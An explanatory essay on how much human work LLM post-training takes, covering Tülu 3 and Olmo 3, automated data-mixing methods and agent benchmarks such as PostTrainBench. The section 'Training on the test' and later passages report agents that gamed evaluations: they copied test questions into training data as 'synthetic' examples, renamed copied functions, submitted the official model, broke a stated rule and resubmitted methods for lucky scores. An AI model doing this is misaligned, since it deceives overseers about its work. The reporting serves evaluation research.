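Olmo 3 has 67 authors, 30 of them marked as core contributors. In his newsletter post on the release, Lambert calls it the biggest project Ai2 had ever taken on and mentions many support staff who are not listed as authors.

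The figures for Llama 3 come from Lambert, who did not work at Meta. In the interview, he said hundreds of people worked on the model, many of them in post-training. In a post about the Tülu 3 release, he put Meta's post-training team at about 200. The team's size does not indicate how long its members spent on any one model.

| Project | People | Time | Who gives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 23 authors, 7 of them core; 10 to 15 active most of the time | About 18 weeks | Its own team |
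| Olmo 3, including pretraining | 67 authors, 30 of them core | 56 days for the final training of the largest Think model | Its own team |
| Llama 3, post-training only | About 200 | Unknown | Lambert, an outsider |

A professor who advised the team once a week counts the same in an author list as an engineer who worked on nothing else. The order of names is not much help either, because academic and industry customs differ. Lambert remarked that his role on Tülu 3 would make him the last author by academic custom and the first by industry custom. Llama 3's annotators, who may well have worked more hours than its researchers, were employed by outside vendors.

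Doubling a team also doesn't double its output. Lambert thinks a project like Tülu 3 becomes a mess with more than 10 to 15 contributors unless it has managers, and delegation then takes up time. Hugging Face's engineers also favour small teams. They estimate that two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, with a few more for areas such as post-training and other languages, though this is advice rather than a record of a project. Dozens of contributors worked for a year on BLOOM, an earlier open model that Hugging Face helped to organise.

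### From Tülu 2 to Tülu 3

Tülu 3 followed Tülu 2, which Ai2 had used to show that DPO worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, and Tülu 2.5, which it had used to compare DPO with PPO. The team could start with working code, experience and a baseline. Lambert says in Interconnects that the team spent little of the four months catching up on what Ai2 already knew.

The Tülu 3 team kept the main lesson of Tülu 2.5, that PPO scored about 1 per cent higher than DPO but was probably not worth the effort. It kept the older data mainly for comparison and for testing its training code. By Lambert's rough figures, Tülu 3 improved on Tülu 2 by about 14 per cent, which he attributes to better data and a better process. The improvement took new work at almost every stage, including prompts for maths and for following precise instructions, a new data mix, and new replies for the preference data.

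### A new base model in OLMo 2

Ai2 next used the Tulu 3 recipe on OLMo 2, its own family of models, and could keep the order of the stages and most of the prompts. But Interconnects warns that changing the base model is harder than moving to a larger model in the same family.

The Tülu 3 team had already tried reinforcement learning on an OLMo model from July 2024, and its score on grade-school maths rose from 60 to 75. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model always levelled off at 87 or 88, whatever the team changed in SFT or DPO. Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody quite knew what set these limits.

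A team with a new base model therefore cannot tell in advance how much each stage will contribute. If reinforcement learning can produce most of the gain in maths, for example, some of the maths data in SFT may be unnecessary. Lambert recommends starting with the same pool of data and trying a few mixes to suit the base model's strengths and weaknesses. The team also needs to renew the preference pairs, because some of the replies come from the model being trained.

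He estimates that the published datasets, used unchanged, would give 80 to 95 per cent of the performance a base model could reach. For the smallest Tülu 3 model, which averaged 65.1, that would mean a score between 52 and 62. The lower figure is below the 60.6 that the model scored after SFT alone, before DPO and RLVR.

### What Olmo 3 had to do again

For Olmo 3, Ai2 again kept the order of the stages and many of the prompts. In his post on the release, Lambert says that the Instruct version evolved from the Tülu 3 pipeline and uses similar datasets and methods, but that almost every data point or piece of training code was refreshed.

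The Think version needed new responses with written-out reasoning. The Instruct version needed new SFT data because it had to call outside tools. It also had to keep its answers short, so the team controlled the length of the replies and added preference pairs from longer conversations. Handling such conversations was a skill the team had dropped from Tülu 3.

Long reasoning also made the old reinforcement learning code too slow. Most of the effort in the reinforcement learning stage went into software that could run stable experiments with long answers, and Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements made training four times as fast. Tülu 3 needed little of this work because its answers were shorter.

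Ai2 saved some work by borrowing from other groups. It used OpenThoughts3 and datasets from Nvidia and the company Prime Intellect, and its method for making preference pairs closely resembles the one Hugging Face used for SmolLM3. But the team still had to clean, document, decontaminate and mix the datasets for reinforcement learning, so each new source adds some checking even though it reduces the number of prompts to write.

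Ai2 also reused people's experience. Sixteen of the 23 Tülu 3 authors, including all seven core contributors, are also Olmo 3 authors. They knew which experiments had failed and why, and much of that isn't in the Tülu 3 paper. Another team can download the same prompts and code but would have to relearn some of those lessons.

### One researcher and eight GPUs

A smaller project better shows what outsiders can do with a published recipe. Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how the company Pluralis repeated the main stages of SmolLM3's post-training on one of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models. The work took one researcher "a matter of weeks" on a single machine with eight GPUs. The introduction gives the model's size as 3 billion parameters, but the experiments describe a model with 1 billion. This is the company's own account, and no outside group has confirmed the results.

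Siri reused Hugging Face's chat template and its data for midtraining, SFT and preference tuning. For reinforcement learning, he used a public set of about 200,000 maths problems with answers that a program could check. He therefore did not have to write prompts, choose a judge or build a data mix. The table shows the scores as percentages, and includes both figures where the account gives two.

| After this stage | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | GSM-Plus (altered maths problems) | GPQA (hard science) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
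|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Midtraining | 34 | 26 | 26 | 15 |
| SFT | 36–37 | 28 | 27 | 46–52 |
| Preference tuning | 37 | 27 | 21–26 | 55–61 |
| Reinforcement learning, best maths run | 72 | 60 | 27 | 57 |

The maths score rose a lot, and the final model also beat the 47 that Meta's own post-trained version scored on IFEval. The GPQA science scores show little, because each question has four options and guessing would give about 25 per cent. Reinforcement learning rewarded only maths, so it is unsurprising that the IFEval and GPQA scores barely improved on those from earlier stages.

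Reuse did not remove all the manual work. Preference tuning keeps a second copy of the model in memory, so Siri had to cut the maximum example length from 24,576 tokens to 8,192 and discard the longer examples. Discarding them changed the balance of Hugging Face's data. Siri suspects the change favoured short answers that follow instructions over difficult reasoning, which would fit the higher IFEval scores and lower GPQA scores.

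Reinforcement learning took the most tuning. Siri adjusted the number of prompts in a batch, the number of answers to each prompt and the size of each training update to keep training stable without running out of memory. He also tried three recent algorithms, two of which gave nearly the same maths scores. The batch settings depended on his machine, so Hugging Face could not have chosen them for him.

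### Does the next recipe get cheaper?

Reuse probably saves a lot of work for a team that only wants to match an existing model. Siri's project supports this, although his model was small and he tested few skills. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that advancing the state of the art takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, so two to four engineers might be enough to apply Tülu 3's methods. He did not test this estimate, and it excludes the months that other people spent finding out what worked.

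Teams that want a better model than the last one seem to use the time saved by reuse to pursue harder goals. Olmo 3 had prompts, methods and experienced staff from Tülu 3, but it added long reasoning, tool use and reinforcement learning for code and conversation. The list of things Ai2 rebuilt suggests that post-training itself took more work. The growth from 23 authors to 67 is only weak evidence of this, since many of the new authors worked on pretraining.

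Recipes continued to grow in early 2026. According to Interconnects, GLM-5, an open model released in February, went through SFT and then three separate rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released a month earlier, with reinforcement learning that combined text and images and also covered code and agent tasks. A team can take its maths prompts from Tülu 3, but that recipe has no data for teaching a model to work with images or carry out long agent tasks.

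## How much of this work can algorithms and AI agents do?

Algorithms can propose the proportions of a data mix, and AI agents can run a small post-training project from start to finish. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it and reads the results without a person approving each step. In most published trials, people had already chosen how to judge the result when the agent started. Agents did much worse in a 2026 study that left more of that judgement to them.

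### Predicting the score of a data mix

For Tülu 3, people set the data mix by reading scores and adding or removing datasets. *RegMix* (2024) describes an automatic method for choosing the mix of pretraining data. A script randomly generates many mixes, each with different proportions of sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. The team trains a small model on each mix for the same number of steps, then measures each model's loss, or prediction error, on text kept out of training.

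Next, the team fits a function that predicts the loss from the proportions. One common choice is the log-linear form

$$\hat L(p)=c+\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,p_i\Big)$$

where the fitted number *a<sub>i</sub>* shows how source *i* affects the loss, and *c* is the part of the loss that no change of mix removes. The lower *a<sub>i</sub>* is compared with the others, the more a larger share of that source helps.

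The team can use this function to compare mixes without training on them. Predicting the loss for a million mixes takes less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor. RegMix fitted its function to models with only 1 million parameters. It then averaged the 100 mixes with the lowest predicted loss, to reduce the effect of an error in any one prediction, and trained the large model on that average. This method works only if mixes rank in the same order for small and large models.

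*Olmix* (2026) trained 128 small models and tested several types of function on held-out mixes. The best type depended on the number of models, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. The log-linear form was consistently best from 75 models upwards. The paper recommends it when a team has at least 3(*m* + 1) models, or three for each number in the formula above, which comes to 27 for eight sources.

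People still have to decide which loss the data mix should minimise. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) makes this choice an explicit step before the search, and one option it covers is the average loss over all the pretraining sources.

A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the data consists of maths and chat, with a share *p* of maths, and the fitted losses are 1 + *e*<sup>−2*p*</sup> for maths and 1 + *e*<sup>−2(1−*p*)</sup> for chat. If the team weights the two losses equally, the best mix is half maths. If it gives maths double weight, the best share is

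$$p=\frac{2+\ln 2}{4}\approx 0.67$$

so about a sixth of the data switches from chat to maths, although no training result has changed.

Later methods save compute or add flexibility, but they still depend on people's choices. *MixMin* (2025) needs only one small model per source and gave similar results with 1 per cent of the training data, but someone has to supply samples of the kind of text the final model should handle well. *RegMix-D* (2026) lets the mix change during training by predicting the next loss from the current one, and a person sets how many times it changes.

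### Why post-training is harder to mix automatically

A team can pretrain a 1-million-parameter model from scratch very quickly, but SFT needs a base model that already handles language, and hardly any useful ones are that small. *FastMix* (2026) faced this problem when mixing SFT data from eight fields for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The paper compared its method with RegMix and a similar one called CLIMB, both of which normally train hundreds of small models. The available cluster could not run hundreds of trials with 1-billion-parameter models, so the paper limited both methods to 64 trials.

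FastMix, which adjusts the proportions by gradient descent, did better than both. This result is less impressive because the other two methods had fewer runs than usual. Still, 64 runs is more than double the 27 that the Olmix rule gives for eight sources, so the limit may not have hurt them much. The Olmix rule is only a rough guide here because it comes from experiments with a different measure and one particular type of function.

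One of the eight fields was dialogue, and its data came from ShareGPT, which Ai2 had rejected over consent. A mixing algorithm works from losses, so it cannot account for consent.

Another obstacle is that the best data proportions for a small model may not suit a larger one, according to *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025). Ai2 found this with Tülu 3's preference data.

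Ai2 could probably have afforded the compute for such a method. If each of its 21 prompt datasets counted as a source, the Olmix rule would call for 66 runs. If each run took as many GPU-hours as the smallest model's final SFT run, all 66 would cost about $25,000, a small part of what the project probably spent on GPUs.

The larger limitation is that the algorithm can only reweight existing data. No set of proportions could have made up for the missing prompts on precise instructions in Tülu 3. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) reports that manual recipes are still common in SFT because they are simple and inexpensive, even though small changes to a mix can change scores a lot.

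### Choosing examples and writing rules

Other algorithms choose individual examples instead of proportions. LESS estimates how much training on each candidate would help with a few examples of the target task, and keeps the most useful candidates. SMART looks for a subset that covers many tasks without much repetition. According to *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, these methods may miss how training on one task affects another, because they rely on similarity of meaning or score each example separately. A person still has to supply the target examples or decide how many candidates to keep.

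Agents can also generate data, and a good tool seems to help them a lot. In March 2026, the open model GLM-4.7 averaged 7.5 as an agent on PostTrainBench, a test of automated post-training. The untrained base models had the same average. With ANDES, a tool for creating synthetic data, GLM-4.7 later scored 33.4. The two results come from different setups, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

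Models have also taken over part of the work of writing verifiers, such as the test cases for Olmo 3's coding problems. In AI safety experiments in 2026, agents wrote their own rules for labelling training data. Writing a new benchmark is harder to automate, because someone has to check that it measures the intended behaviour. The researchers in the 2026 experiments validated their benchmarks before the agents began, and list automatic test-writing as future work.

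### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the whole post-training process. Each agent was given a base model with up to 4 billion parameters, one benchmark to improve, and ten hours on a single GPU. It could search the internet but received no data, training code or settings. A full trial consists of 28 separate projects, one for each combination of four base models, including the one behind SmolLM3, and seven benchmarks.

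In one project, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model's coding. It found a public dataset, wrote a training program and added a filter for benchmark questions. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after almost six hours with 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and fixed an error caused by a missing file. It then trained on 30,000 examples, and the Gemma model's final HumanEval score was 37.3 per cent, up from zero. The project took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees.

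The overall score is a weighted average over the seven benchmarks. The weight of benchmark *i* is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where the two scores belong to the developers' own post-trained models and to the base models. A benchmark counts for more if official post-training raised its score by less. The science test GPQA therefore makes up about 22 per cent of the average, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions, about 7 per cent.

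This weighting rewards some easy improvements. The base models often answer GPQA questions in the wrong format, so they score 8.5 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An agent that only taught them to pick a letter at random would raise the overall average by almost four points. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raises the average from 7.5 to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and use the right format.

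The best agent in their March paper, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2. Jack Clark summed up the result in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, by saying that agents could do the technical work, "but not as well as humans". *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports much higher scores for newer systems. The table shows percentages averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Base models | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official models |
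|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
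| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **23.2** | **36.2** | **39.0** | **51.1** |

Opus 4.6 closed 36 per cent of the gap between the base and official models, and TrainExplorer closed 72 per cent. Most of the remaining gap is in competition maths and creative writing.

TrainExplorer is a set of cooperating agents built on GLM-5.2, an open model. The same model scored 31.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. The TrainExplorer researchers think general agents rarely abandon their first strategy and change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. Rank and colleagues had also seen agents stick with their first strategy. Every agent they tested relied mainly on SFT, and preference tuning appeared only once.

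To counter these habits, the researchers collected more than 300 papers on training methods for the agents to consult. They also allowed only one change per experiment, a rule Hugging Face's engineers follow. TrainExplorer switched strategy 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code. In a trial with the smallest base model, the average fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planning step and to 34.2 without the one-change rule, so part of the improvement came from people writing down how an experienced team works.

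The comparison with official models favours each side in a different way. Official post-training uses far more compute, according to the PostTrainBench website, but the agents could train a separate model for each benchmark, while an official model has to do well at everything. One agent trained a Gemma model to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 for Google's version, and nobody checked what it had lost on other tasks. Rank and colleagues also count GPQA as a win for the agents, by 33 per cent to 31. That is a difference of about nine questions out of 448, which could easily be chance.

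The agents could also score their models on the target benchmark while they worked. In the Gemma coding project, the agent tested on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Gains measured this way may not carry over to a new test, as happened with Tülu 3's persona data.

Some runs still involved human help. Many agents stopped well before the ten hours were up, and the website lists separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped.

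### Training on the test

Rank and colleagues forbade agents from training on test questions, altering the test or submitting a different model. They used a language model to check each project's code for violations, and gave any flagged project the base model's score. In one audit of newly tested agents, the checks raised 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 flags in 84 projects, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

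Some cases look like ordinary mistakes. The BFCL questions sit in a public file labelled as training data, and one agent repeatedly used them for training. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset with problems derived from HumanEval. Other cases are harder to excuse. Agents copied test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples, and in one project Opus 4.6 renamed the copied functions. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official model.

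Telling an agent the rules did not always stop it from breaking them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one project that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed runs, it used them anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

The inspecting model can miss real cases and flag false ones, so the count of 23 is approximate. The finding still means that anyone who delegates post-training to an agent needs a way to audit the data as well as the score.

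### Automated researchers and 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a narrower job and much more structure. The three researchers, two of them affiliated with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
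- obeying disguised harmful requests
- following instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting flaws in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and shared the results. Each method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a second program based on Opus 4.8 checked their code before it ran.

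Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks, and combined the shares with a geometric mean:

$$G=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}\right)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but *G* is zero. An agent therefore gains nothing by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, maths or instruction following.

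For all ten faults, the top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so broader gains depended on the variety of tests that people had assembled.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck.

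The humans' lack of a second attempt probably matters a lot. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result would normally adjust the method and try again, as the agents did. The experiment therefore compares the agents' long search with the humans' first attempts.

The difference in price is more convincing. Claude cost about $4 per agent per hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and paying a researcher to work on one idea for eight hours cost up to $1,200. These figures exclude GPUs and the work of choosing and validating the benchmarks.

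Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same survey of published research, so the result suggests only that one more idea from an expert added little.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The training data contained only about 2,400 examples, which Chen and colleagues contrast with Tülu 3's roughly 300,000 preference pairs. That comparison is weak, because Tülu 3's pairs also taught general skills and the early Opus version had already had some safety training. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise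 the audit score.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ai2 openly did something similar when it trained Tülu 3 with several random seeds and kept the best model. People set the rule that determines whether this is cheating or sensible practice.

### When the agent has to judge its own work

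Opus 4.8 did far worse in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human teams, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of its budget for the model.

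Automated reviewers told the agents about many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not redesign the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question, although Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to explain the rejections. The comparison with Chen's experiment is also imperfect, because those agents worked in a group and got a score after half an hour of training. But both studies used the same model, and it succeeded where people had already defined what counted as an improvement.

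### Will agents absorb the rest?

There is a good case that the remaining manual steps are temporary. The best PostTrainBench score rose from 23 to 39 within a year, and agents already do much of the Tülu 3 team's day-to-day work, such as finding datasets, fixing code and trying different learning rates. Developers say they use agents for this work too. Kirgis and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though they add that this does not appear in the 81-page safety document. An agent that costs $4 an hour can also run searches that no team would pay people to do.

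The opposing view is that people will spend their time on goals, tests and audits instead. Chen and colleagues interpret their own results this way, suggesting that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Agents have no target for faults that nobody has yet measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that where work is hard to check, agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

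The evidence so far fits the second view better but doesn't settle the question. TrainExplorer defines automated post-training as a search for the highest score under a fixed evaluator, and PostTrainBench works the same way. Because the evaluator is chosen in advance, such trials cannot show whether an agent could choose a good one. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing this, but their result could change with better models.

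However, more skilled agents would not settle every choice. An agent could have found Tülu 3's trade-off between maths and safety faster than Ai2 did, but someone would still have had to decide whether to accept it.
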